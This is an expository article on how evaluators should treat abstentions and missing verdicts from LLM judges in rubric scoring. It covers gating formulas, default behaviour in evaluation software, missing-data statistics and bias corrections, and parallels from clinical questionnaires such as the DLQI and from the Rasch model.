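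Lv and colleagues propose a softer gate for criteria that depend on one another. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should shrink if the facts are wrong. Let $p_i$ be the judge's probability for a criterion and $\hat q_j$ the probability that its prerequisite holds. The adjusted probability is

$$\hat q_i = p_i\left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion applies only when the prerequisite holds. Suppose a criterion has probability 0.9, the judge abstains on its strong prerequisite, and an evaluator fills in 0.5 for that prerequisite. The criterion's adjusted probability is 0.9 · (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.54, so the abstention reduces its credit without removing it.

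The softer gate did well in training, although the experiments didn't involve abstention. The table gives scores on three benchmarks for health, writing and law, averaged over three runs.

| Model trained | Plain weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues consider hard gates brittle when judges make errors, and a gate that closes at every abstention would be even more brittle. The result doesn't refute the work of Yu and colleagues, whose gate depends on a few essential criteria. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on each of three datasets, but no comparison shows how much of that gain came from the gate.

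The soft gate mishandles positive-weight criteria that apply only under some condition. If the condition is false, the criterion adds nothing to the numerator, but its weight stays in the denominator. This applies the zero rule to a criterion that should be skipped. Penalties don't have this problem.

### Panels in which some judges abstain

With a panel, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine verdicts with abstentions before computing the total. Suppose three judges grade B for response X, and one returns "met" while the other two abstain. If the evaluator ignores abstentions, B is met and X scores 0.90 based on a single vote. If a verdict needs a majority of the whole panel, B remains undecided, and X's total depends on the rule for missing verdicts. If the evaluator counts abstentions as 0 and averages the votes, B gets a value of one third and X scores 0.70.

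The order of the steps also matters. If each judge first computes its own total under the skip rule, the three totals are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.87. Combining the votes on B first and ignoring the abstentions gives a total of 0.90.

An abstention can also change which judge has the deciding vote. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example panel in which Claude has a weight of 1.2 and GPT-4.1 and Gemini have 1.0 each. When all three vote, any two outvote the third, so the weights make no difference. If Gemini abstains and the other two disagree, Claude's verdict always wins the weighted vote. If Claude abstains and the other two disagree, the vote is tied.

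A quorum, such as verdicts from at least two of three judges, prevents one judge from settling a criterion alone. Whether it should apply depends on why the other judges abstained. If only one judge could open the attached laboratory report, its verdict is the best available, and the others' abstentions aren't evidence about B. If all three had the same evidence, two abstentions are a reason to suspect that the third judge guessed.

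### What evaluation software does by default

Many evaluators never choose a rule for totaling partial scores, because their software applies one by default. Such a default is silent if users can't tell from the final score that a verdict is missing.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect but leaves a case "unscored" if a built-in grader's verdict is unreadable, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. It drops unscored cases from the average but reports how many there are, and it can record whether the model, the grader or the scoring code failed. The documentation gives an example with four cases. The model gets the first right and the second wrong, the scoring code fails on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. If the run continues after the failure, its accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy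 would be 0.25 if the last two cases counted as incorrect and 0.75 if they counted as correct.

If Inspect runs a case twice and one result is correct while the other is unscored, the default average is 1.0 and the summary reports no unscored cases. Only the individual results show the missing verdict. When a user turns on retries for errors, Inspect can rerun the whole case, including the model's answer, so the retry may grade a different response.

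Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's framework, has four strategies for handling abstentions, called SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. SKIP is the default, and their benchmark runs use it unless they note otherwise. They describe FAIL, which treats an abstention as a failure, as the conservative option. FAIL gives the same score as ZERO on a positive criterion, so the two can differ only on penalties, where a failure should mean that the penalty applies. Users who rely on that difference can test it on a rubric with a single unassessed penalty.

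With SKIP, the total doesn't show whether the judge abstained, although the detailed report keeps every verdict. The published formula also produces two odd edge cases. If the judge abstains on every criterion, the score is 0, the same as for a response that fails everything. If the judge abstains on A to D and finds no invented citations under E, only the penalty remains, so the score starts at 1 and nothing is deducted. Abstaining on E as well would drop the score from 1 to 0. Requiring a minimum coverage would catch both cases.

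Promptfoo, a testing tool, applies a worst-case rule to failed judge calls. Users can invert a check so that it passes when an agent did not reach a forbidden goal. If the judge call fails or returns unreadable output, the inverted check still fails, so these errors can't make a run count as safe.

In Drupal's *Rubrics and deterministic checks*, a check fails if the rubric's author made a mistake, such as specifying a path that leads nowhere. A group of checks with nothing the software can execute is treated as non-executable, not failed. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* reports inference errors separately but states no rule for a single criterion without a score. It describes the total as a sum of weighted scores, and in a plain sum a missing score has the same effect as a 0. The effect is limited because the tool bases its final choice between two responses on the judge's stated preference, not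 on these totals.

Braintrust, an evaluation platform, leaves the decision to whoever writes the scoring function. Its Java library lets the user supply fallback scores after an error or return an empty list to skip the case. But users often copy example code, and the examples are inconsistent. When a case has no reference answer, the exact-match scorer returns no score in the TypeScript, Python and Ruby versions but silently returns 0 in the Java version.

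## When missing verdicts bias the total, and how to correct it

Dropping missing verdicts can bias a benchmark's average, and grading more responses doesn't fix it. Suppose a judge is given 1,000 responses to grade on one criterion, and 500 of them meet it. The judge abstains on 10 percent of the passes and 40 percent of the failures, and every verdict it gives is right.

| | True passes | True failures | All |
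|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a verdict | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| Judge abstained | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Skipping the abstentions gives a pass rate of 450/750, or 60 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent. Scoring them as zero gives 45 percent, and giving them half credit gives 57.5 percent.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

Whether skipping causes bias depends on why the verdicts are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts can safely ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now distinguish three such processes, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

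Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. For an automated judge, the equivalent is an outage that interrupts calls regardless of their content. Skipping the missing verdicts then makes the total somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst observes. The scale may fail more often on soft surfaces, but on any one surface its failures are unrelated to the weights. Similarly, a judge may abstain more on long responses, but among responses of the same length, it abstains equally often on those that pass and those that fail. The name is misleading because the abstentions aren't random overall. If long responses also fail more often, skipping the abstentions inflates the pass rate, but the evaluator can correct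 for length.

Data are missing not at random if, among cases that otherwise look alike, the chance that a value is missing still depends on the value itself. For example, a scale may fail more often under heavy objects. Similarly, a judge may answer "cannot assess" more often when the right verdict is "unmet", for instance because it can't tell a missing argument from one it failed to follow.

Criteria that don't apply have no true verdict to recover, so the evaluator should remove them before using any of the corrections below.

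Stored verdicts can rule out the first mechanism but can't separate the other two. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, recommend testing which observed variables predict that a value is missing. If length predicts abstention, the verdicts aren't missing completely at random. But testing whether abstention also depends on the true verdict would require the missing verdicts. The same problem affects measurements of a judge's accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that accuracy on the judged cases equals accuracy on all cases only under assumptions about why verdicts are missing.

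### The bias from skipping

Let $Y$ be 1 if a response truly passes and 0 if it fails, and let $R$ be 1 if the judge gives a verdict and 0 if it abstains. The mean of $R$ is the coverage, $c$. Skipping estimates the mean of $Y$ among the judged responses, which is $E[YR]/c$. Its bias is therefore

$$\frac{E[YR]}{c} - E[Y] = \frac{E[YR]-E[Y]\,E[R]}{c} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)}{c}.$$

The bias is the covariance between the true verdict and being judged, divided by coverage. In the example, $E[YR]$ is 0.45 and $E[Y]\,E[R]$ is 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.375. The covariance is the difference, 0.075, and dividing it by the coverage of 0.75 gives a bias of 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

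For a met-or-unmet criterion with true pass rate $\theta$, the covariance equals

$$\theta(1-\theta)\,(r_{\text{pass}} - r_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $r_{\text{pass}}$ and $r_{\text{fail}}$ are the judge's coverage on passes and on failures, here 0.9 and 0.6. If the judge abstained on 25 percent of both, it would leave just as many verdicts missing, but the bias would be zero. High coverage limits the damage. With abstentions on 2 percent of passes and 8 percent of failures, coverage is 95 percent and the bias is 1.6 points.

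Comparisons between systems are safe only if the bias is similar for each. Suppose a second system truly passes 55 percent of the time, and the judge abstains equally often on its passes and failures. Skipping the missing verdicts gives this system 55 percent and the first system 60 percent, so the worse system ranks higher.

If a rubric's total involves no clipping and no essential criteria, its average over many responses is the weighted average of the criteria's pass rates. If a criterion carries 3 of the rubric's 10 points, an error of 10 percentage points in its pass rate shifts the average total by 3 percentage points. The evaluator can therefore correct each criterion's pass rate and then combine the corrected rates. Software usually skips criteria with missing verdicts within each response instead, which makes the bias harder to trace because every abstention also changes the weights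 of the other criteria.

### Bounds without assumptions

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, ask what the data show if the analyst assumes nothing about the missing values. The result is the same kind of interval as for a single response's total, now for a whole benchmark. With $p_{\text{obs}}$ for the pass rate among judged responses,

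$$c\,p_{\text{obs}} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; c\,p_{\text{obs}} + (1-c).$$

In the example, the bounds are 45 and 70 percent. The gap between them equals the share of missing verdicts, so a benchmark ten times as large with the same share missing would have the same gap.

Horowitz and Manski apply the formula to a US survey in which 5,556 of 6,812 sampled people gave their employment status, and 78 percent of those had jobs. The employment rate in the whole population could be from 63.6 to 82.1 percent. The missing answers created far more uncertainty than sampling error, which moved each bound by little more than a percentage point.

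The survey's published weights gave an estimate of 79.6 percent. This implies that 86.7 percent of the people who didn't answer had jobs, although other research had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the survey. An evaluator can also check what a benchmark score implies about the missing verdicts. Reporting 60 percent in the example assumes that 60 percent of the abstentions are passes, which is hard to believe if the judge tends to abstain on weak responses.

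If a rival with no missing verdicts has a pass rate outside the bounds, the ranking is clear. If the rival's rate is 55 percent, the rival is better unless more than 40 percent of the abstentions would have been passes. The evaluator can judge how plausible that is.

When coverage is low, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in judges of text and images, let judges answer "N/A", excluded those cases from its scores and reported their share separately. On one group of tests, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL answered "N/A" nearly half the time. At that coverage, the bounds on a pass rate would be about 50 percentage points apart.

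### Auditing a sample of the abstentions

A small number of human labels can replace the bounds with an estimate. Suppose people label a random 50 of the 250 abstentions and find that 10 of them, or 20 percent, pass. With $\hat\varphi$ for this share, the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = c\,p_{\text{obs}} + (1-c)\,\hat\varphi = 0.45 + 0.25\cdot 0.2 = 0.50.$$

Its standard error with $n$ labels is

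$$(1-c)\sqrt{\frac{\hat\varphi(1-\hat\varphi)}{n}} = 0.25\sqrt{\frac{0.2\cdot 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. This describes the 1,000 responses at hand. If they are themselves a sample of what the system might write, the standard error is about 2 points.

The audit needs few labels because the uncertainty applies only to the missing quarter of the verdicts. If people instead labelled 50 responses from the whole set and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 7 points. The audit also works for all three mechanisms because it measures the abstained cases directly.

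This correction requires a random sample of the abstentions. If the annotators choose cases that look easy, whether a case gets labeled may again depend on its verdict. The annotators may also be unable to decide some cases. If they can't decide 5 of the 50, about a tenth of the abstentions remain unknown, and the evaluator can report bounds 2.5 points apart to account for them.

### Weighting and imputation

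Without human labels, an evaluator can try to predict the missing verdicts from what is known about the responses. Suppose the 1,000 responses in the example are half short and half long:

| | Responses | Judged | Passes among judged | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Long | 500 | 250 | 50 | 250 |

The totals are the same as before. Suppose also that verdicts are missing at random given length, so the unjudged long responses pass 20 percent of the time, just as the judged ones do.

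**Inverse-probability weighting** gives each judged response a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being judged, $\pi(x_i)$, where $x_i$ stands for the observed features:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi(x_i)}.$$

The judge decided half of the long responses, so each long response it decided counts twice. The estimate is (400 + 2 · 50)/1,000 = 50 percent. The method works only if verdicts are missing at random, the probabilities are right, and every kind of response has some chance of being judged. If that chance is only 2 percent, one verdict counts as 50 responses, and the estimate becomes unstable. Carpenter and Smuk suggest comparing the results with and without the largest weights.

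Horowitz and Manski show that carelessly chosen weights can produce an impossible estimate. For example, an evaluator might compute weights from abstentions across the whole rubric and apply them to a criterion on which the judge never abstained. That criterion's pass rate is already known, so weighting can only make the estimate wrong.

**Multiple imputation** fills in the missing verdicts at random, using probabilities estimated from similar judged responses, and repeats this to make $K$ complete datasets. The final estimate is the mean of the $K$ pass rates:

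$$\hat\theta_{\text{MI}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\theta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)B.$$

$W$ is the average of the usual sampling variances, and $B$ is the variance between the $K$ estimates. In the example, each dataset contains about 50 passes among the 250 abstentions, so the mean is again close to 50 percent. Treating one filled-in dataset as real would give a standard error of 1.6 points for the system's long-run pass rate. Multiple imputation gives 1.8 because $B$ includes the uncertainty from filling in the missing verdicts. The method requires that verdicts be missing at random and that the model predicting them be good. Each round should also redraw the estimated probabilities, since they are uncertain too.

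Imputed values cannot take the estimate outside the bounds, but they can miss a pattern that the imputation model leaves out. In one of Carpenter and Smuk's examples, a standard imputation removed most of a curved relationship from the results because its model allowed only straight-line relationships.

**Doubly robust estimates** combine a model $m(x)$ of the pass rate with the probabilities $\pi(x)$:

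$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(x_i) + \frac{R_i\,\big(Y_i - m(x_i)\big)}{\pi(x_i)}\right].$$

The first term predicts every verdict, and the second corrects the predictions by their weighted errors on the judged responses. If verdicts are missing at random, only one of the two models, for pass rates or for the probability of being judged, has to be right. Suppose the evaluator predicts a 60 percent pass rate for both short and long responses but has the right probabilities of being judged. The weighted errors add up to 400 − 300 = 100 on short responses and 2 · (50 − 150) = −200 on long ones, so the estimate is 0.6 − 100/1,000 = 0.5, or 50 percent. If the evaluator instead has the right pass rates but uses a constant probability of 0.75, the estimate is also 50 percent. If it uses both the 60 percent pass rate and the constant probability, the estimate returns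 to 60 percent.

### Why the judged cases are not enough

All of these methods assume that the unjudged long responses resemble the judged ones. Suppose instead that 200 of the 250 pass, perhaps because the judge abstains when a long response makes a correct but difficult argument. The true pass rate is then 65 percent. The table by length doesn't change, because it contains no verdicts for the abstained cases, so all three methods still give 50 percent. Any number of passes from 0 to 250 fits the table, so no calculation on the table alone can find the true number. Adjusting for more observed features may make the assumption more plausible but can't test it.

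A fixed confidence threshold also makes missing verdicts harder to correct for, because a judge that always abstains below 90 percent confidence leaves no low-confidence verdicts to weight or learn from. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats abstentions as missing data and estimates how well a classifier would have done had it been unable to abstain, but its doubly robust intervals require abstentions to be partly random. The evaluator could keep a random share of the low-confidence verdicts, but those would show only what the judge would have guessed. Checking those guesses would still take people or another reliable source.

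A second judge can sometimes replace labels, but this requires a different assumption. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, study customer ratings that are missing for reasons tied to the rating itself. They have a language model assess each conversation and assume that, given the true rating and any other observed variables they condition on, its assessment is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The assessments need not be accurate. In tests on real dialogues with partly simulated data, the assessments narrowed the bounds by about 89 percent.

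For a rubric, the evaluator could have a second judge grade all 1,000 responses. Suppose that, on the 750 cases with known verdicts, it passes 90 percent of the true passes and 20 percent of the failures. If it passes 34 percent of the 250 abstentions, the estimated share of true passes among them is (0.34 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 20 percent, the same as in the human audit. But the cases the first judge abstains on may be hard for the second judge too. If the second judge wrongly passes 40 percent of the failures among them, it passes half of the abstentions, and the corrected total is 55.7 percent instead of 50.

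### Wrong verdicts as well as missing ones

So far, every verdict the judge gave was right. Suppose now that it passes only 90 percent of the true passes it judges (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and fails only 80 percent of the true failures (its specificity, $q_0$). Of the 750 judged responses, it passes 405 + 60 = 465, or 62 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With $\hat p$ for the share of responses the judge passes,

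$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-q_0)}{q_1 - (1-q_0)} = \frac{0.62 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.60.$$

This recovers the true pass rate among the judged responses but does not correct the bias from abstention. Combining that rate with the audit gives 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 50 percent.

One formula can also correct both errors. If abstentions count as fails throughout, the judge passes 46.5 percent of all responses. It passes 81 percent of the true passes (0.9 · 0.9) and 12 percent of the true failures (0.6 · 0.2), so the corrected pass rate is (0.465 − 0.12)/(0.81 − 0.12) = 50 percent. The human labels used to estimate the 81 and 12 percent rates must include responses on which the judge abstained.

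Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, while the interval from uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals were also reliable on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested on that data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

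Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, measures the judge's average error instead of its two error rates. People label a random sample of $m$ responses, and the evaluator subtracts the average error found there from the judge's overall score. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, with $\hat Y_j$ for the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ for the human one,

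$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big).$$

$\hat Y_j$ doesn't have to be 0 or 1, so an abstention can count as half credit. The judge's score in the example is then (465 + 125)/1,000 = 59 percent. A random labelled sample would show that this score is about 9 points too high on average, and subtracting that error gives an estimate of 50 percent. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone. With this correction, the credit given to abstentions affects only the precision of the estimate, as long as the sample includes abstentions in their natural proportion.

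A tuned version, PPI++, chooses how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ are the human and judge pass rates on the labelled sample. The best $\lambda$ falls toward 0 as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate uses only the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that no method beats the tuned version for yes-or-no verdicts in their setting.

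Lee and colleagues favor the older Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled set has a different pass rate. Suppose the evaluator reuses labels from an earlier set in which 80 percent of responses passed. With the same error rates, the judge would have passed 76 percent of that set, which is 4 points too low. On the 750 judged responses, its pass rate is 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would therefore give 66 percent instead of 60, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60.

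That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both sets, but those rates may differ when the responses come from different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, hardly distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's.

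| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the result worse because it divides any mismatch by $q_1 - (1-q_0)$, which is close to 0 for a poor judge. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but its interval still missed the true value. Abstention rates, like error rates, can differ between systems, so an evaluator should audit each system's abstentions separately.

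Labels from escalated cases can't replace the random sample, because they cover only cases the judge was unsure of. Most research on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Newer methods relax this assumption, but it is simpler to label every escalated case and a random sample of the accepted ones.

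### Rankings with missing scores

Sometimes a system has no score for an entire task, for instance because running it was too expensive. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that evaluators usually drop the incomplete data or the task. They propose replacing scores with rankings instead. If system A beats B on a task and C has no score, C could rank first, second or last. The method gives these three rankings equal weight, so A beats C in two thirds of them and B beats C in one third. It then adds up these shares over all tasks and ranks the systems by their totals, which is called a Borda count.

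On this task, A gets 1.67 wins, C gets 1 and B gets 0.33. Himmi and colleagues report that the method is more robust than existing ones when scores are missing. But the equal weights in effect assume that C's score is missing for reasons unrelated to its performance. If C's developer withheld a result that would have put it last, C gets 1 win instead of 0 and ranks above B.

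## What tests and questionnaires do with missing items

Psychologists also use the skip rule, under the name prorating. When someone leaves questions blank, the mean of the answered questions stands in for the rest. If a scale has $k$ questions and the $m$ answered ones add up to $S$, then

$$\text{prorated total} = k\cdot\frac{S}{m}.$$

*Risk and Resilience Factors Impacting Treatment Compliance and Functional Impairment among Adolescents*, a study of teenagers with chronic pain, gives the example of a participant who answers five of eight questions and scores 2 on each. The answers add up to 10, so the prorated total is 8 · 10/5 = 16.

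That study prorates a scale only if fewer than half of its questions are missing. Many patient questionnaires have a similar rule, which *Missing data considerations for patient reported outcome measures in randomized controlled trials* calls the "Half Rule". The equivalent for a rubric is to require verdicts on criteria that carry more than half of the total weight.

### How well prorating works

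Prorating can work well when little is missing. *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence* compared six methods for handling simulated missing answers in a short questionnaire for smokers, and prorating did best overall. It shifted the mean score by at most 0.3 percent when 9 percent of the data was missing, and by up to 6 percent when 35 percent was missing.

In the clinical trial simulations in *Missing data considerations*, the half rule also did better than discarding every incomplete questionnaire, at least when answers were missing at random. Multiple imputation of each missing answer did even better on questionnaires with a complex structure. It usually worked well on simple ones too, but there it risked showing nonexistent treatment effects when the value of an answer affected whether it was missing.

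Mazza, Enders and Ruehlman published the best-known critique of prorating in 2015. In their simulations, prorating caused bias when the questions differed in their average scores or in how strongly they correlated with each other, even if answers were missing completely at random.

For example, suppose a rubric has two criteria of equal weight, an easy one that 90 percent of responses meet and a hard one that 30 percent meet, so the true average score is 60 percent. Calls to the judge about the hard criterion fail for a random half of the responses. The responses with both verdicts average 60 percent and those with only the easy verdict average 90 percent, so the prorated average is 75 percent. This average is too high because the failures removed only verdicts on the hard criterion, even though they were unrelated to the quality of the responses. Computing each criterion's pass rate first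 and then averaging the two rates gives the correct 60 percent.

Mazza and colleagues recommend treating the total as missing whenever any answer is missing, then using a maximum-likelihood model that takes the answered questions as extra information about the missing totals. In their simulations, this gave much more statistical power than handling missing totals without the individual answers. The method estimates averages and relationships across many people, so it could estimate a benchmark's mean score but not the total for a single response.

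### "Not relevant" in the Dermatology Life Quality Index

The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) asks patients ten questions about how a skin disease affected their lives over the past week. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "very much", and a total above 10 out of 30 means the disease severely affects the patient's life. Eight questions, including those on sport, work and sex, also offer the answer "not relevant". According to Cardiff University's *Dermatology Life Quality Index*, the official guide, that answer scores 0.

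Higher DLQI scores mean worse quality of life, so scoring "not relevant" as 0 can make patients look healthier than they are. A patient who has given up sport because of severe psoriasis may mark the sport question "not relevant" and get the same 0 as someone who plays without difficulty. Many treatment guidelines require a score above 10 for stronger drugs, so the lower score can affect treatment.

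Barbieri and Gelfand examined these answers in 1,733 people with psoriasis in the United States. HealthDay's *DLQI with 'not relevant' answers may underrate psoriasis severity* (2019) reports that 24 percent had marked at least one question "not relevant". Among the 532 patients with totals above 5, the share was 37 percent. The DLQI scores "not relevant" the same as "not at all", but people who answered "not relevant" had worse psoriasis, both by a clinical severity index and by their own ratings of their health.

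Rencz, Gulácsi and colleagues (2018), in *Proposal of a new scoring formula for the Dermatology Life Quality Index*, had already suggested prorating. Their version, the DLQI-R, adjusts the total for the number $n$ of "not relevant" answers:

$$\text{DLQI-R} = \text{DLQI}\cdot\frac{10}{10-n}.$$

Under the new formula, a patient with 9 points and two "not relevant" answers scores 9 · 10/8 = 11.25, which is above the threshold for stronger treatment. In a sample of 242 people with psoriasis, the formula raised the mean score from 9.99 to 11.0, and eight more patients met a combined threshold for the DLQI and the clinical severity index. The correlation between the two measures rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

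The effect is larger among the patients whose scores change. *DLQI-R scoring improves the discriminatory power of the Dermatology Life Quality Index* (Rencz, Gulácsi and colleagues, 2019) covers 637 patients with psoriasis or one of two rarer skin diseases, 261 of whom had marked at least one item "not relevant". With DLQI-R scoring, the mean score of those 261 rose from 6.51 to 8.41, and 60 of the 637 patients moved to a different severity category.

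In that study, the DLQI-R also distinguished better between patients, as measured by Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers spread over more categories. For single questions, this is partly automatic, because the DLQI-R counts "not relevant" and "not at all" as two categories instead of one, and splitting a category can never lower the entropy. The total scores also had higher entropy, which isn't automatic, but a more spread-out score isn't necessarily more accurate. Better evidence comes from a 12-week trial cited in the study, in which the DLQI-R responded more to changes in the patients' condition.

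The DLQI-R also doesn't require patients to answer at least half the questions. Five of the 637 patients marked "not relevant" on all eight questions that allow that answer, so the formula multiplied their scores by five. In the 2018 sample, limiting the correction to patients with at most two or three such answers hardly changed the results.

Finlay and Sampogna (2018), in *What do scores mean?*, opposed the new formula. Finlay helped create the DLQI and receives royalties from it. The two write that the developers considered this adjustment in the early 1990s and rejected it as too complicated for a busy clinic. They also point out that "not relevant" can be a real zero, since some people wouldn't play sport even in perfect health. Thousands of studies rely on the original scoring, so the new scores would need separate validation, including new severity categories. They argue that the guidelines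 are part of the problem, because a score should inform a doctor's decision rather than dictate it.

The objection about complexity is weak now that software can do the calculation. The other objections are stronger. Barbieri and Gelfand, whose data exposed the problem, didn't recommend the DLQI-R either and asked for more refinement and validation. Having many versions is also a drawback. A 2021 review by Rencz, Szabó and Brodszky, *Questionnaire Modifications and Alternative Scoring Methods of the Dermatology Life Quality Index*, found 59 modifications of the DLQI, most without complete evidence of quality.

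Much of the dispute arises because one answer option covers two situations. For a patient who was never interested in sport, 0 is a fair measure of the disease's effect, and prorating makes the score too high. For a patient who had to give up sport, the right score may be 3, and prorating will usually make the score too low. The DLQI's question about work avoids some of this confusion by first asking whether the skin disease prevented the patient from working, and scoring a "yes" as 3. A rubric can avoid some of the same confusion by having separate labels for a judge's reasons to abstain.

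### The Rasch model

Prorating also ignores how hard the missing questions were. Test designers deal with this through item response theory, which describes each answer as the result of a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Its simplest model carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. With $\theta$ for ability and $b_i$ for the difficulty of question $i$, the probability of a correct answer is

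$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent when ability is one unit lower.

In a rubric, the response corresponds to the person and each criterion to a question. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria with difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2. The judge decides only the two easy criteria for one response and only the two hard criteria for another. Each response passes one of its two decided criteria, so prorating gives both 50 percent.

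The usual estimate of $\theta$ is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. For the first response, the expected number of passes on the easy criteria has to be 1, which is the case at $\theta = -1.5$. For the second, the estimate is 1.5. The model then predicts how likely each response is to pass all four criteria:

| Criterion's difficulty | First response, $\theta=-1.5$ | Second response, $\theta=1.5$ |
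|---|---|---|
| −2 | 62% | 97% |
| −1 | 38% | 92% |
| 1 | 8% | 62% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| Predicted score | 28% | 72% |

The first response failed one of two easy criteria, so it would probably fail the hard ones too. The second passed a hard criterion and would probably pass both easy ones. If the criteria had different weights, the evaluator would apply those weights to the predicted probabilities.

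The international school survey PISA relies on models of this family because its students don't all answer the same questions. Each student gets only part of the full set (OECD, *PISA 2015 Technical Report*, 2017), so comparing raw percentages would penalize students who happened to get harder questions.

Two verdicts are too few to estimate ability precisely. Each ability in the example has a standard error of about 1.5, so the gap of 3 between the responses could be due to chance. If a response passes every criterion the judge decides, the estimate is infinite, and the evaluator has to add an assumption about which abilities are plausible.

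Exam boards estimate item difficulties from thousands of students, but a rubric written for a single prompt may apply to only a few responses. With 16 responses, the standard error of a criterion's difficulty is at least 0.5, even if the abilities are known exactly. The model therefore suits rubrics that an evaluator reuses across many responses. It also assumes that one underlying quality drives all the verdicts, which is doubtful for a rubric that covers both tone and factual accuracy.

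Even with the right difficulties, the model corrects only for how hard the judged criteria are. If a judge tends to abstain on a criterion because the response fails it, the model still overestimates ability.

Rencz, Mitev and colleagues (2021) examined the dispute over the DLQI in *A Rasch model analysis of two interpretations of ‘not relevant’ responses*. They fitted a Rasch model for answers with several levels to data from 425 people with psoriasis, first counting "not relevant" as 0 and then leaving those answers out. The questions on sport, work and sex didn't fit the model when "not relevant" counted as 0, but every question fit when those answers were left out. The number of questions that worked differently for men and women fell from six to four.

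The evidence is strongest for the question on sport. Its outfit, a measure of how far the answers differ from the model's predictions, improved from 1.38 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the question on work, it changed only from 1.15 to 1.13. That question may have passed the second test mainly because fewer answers were left, which made a problem harder to detect.

Rencz and colleagues conclude that the results support the DLQI-R. But their Rasch model leaves "not relevant" answers out, while the DLQI-R in effect replaces them with the patient's average on the other questions. The three questions that patients most often called "not relevant" had difficulties between 0.41 and 1.10, while the other seven averaged 0.16. A higher difficulty means that patients need a greater overall burden before they report a problem. Someone who skips these questions would therefore probably have scored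 below their own average on them, so the DLQI-R probably corrects too much. A Rasch score would take the difficulties into account.

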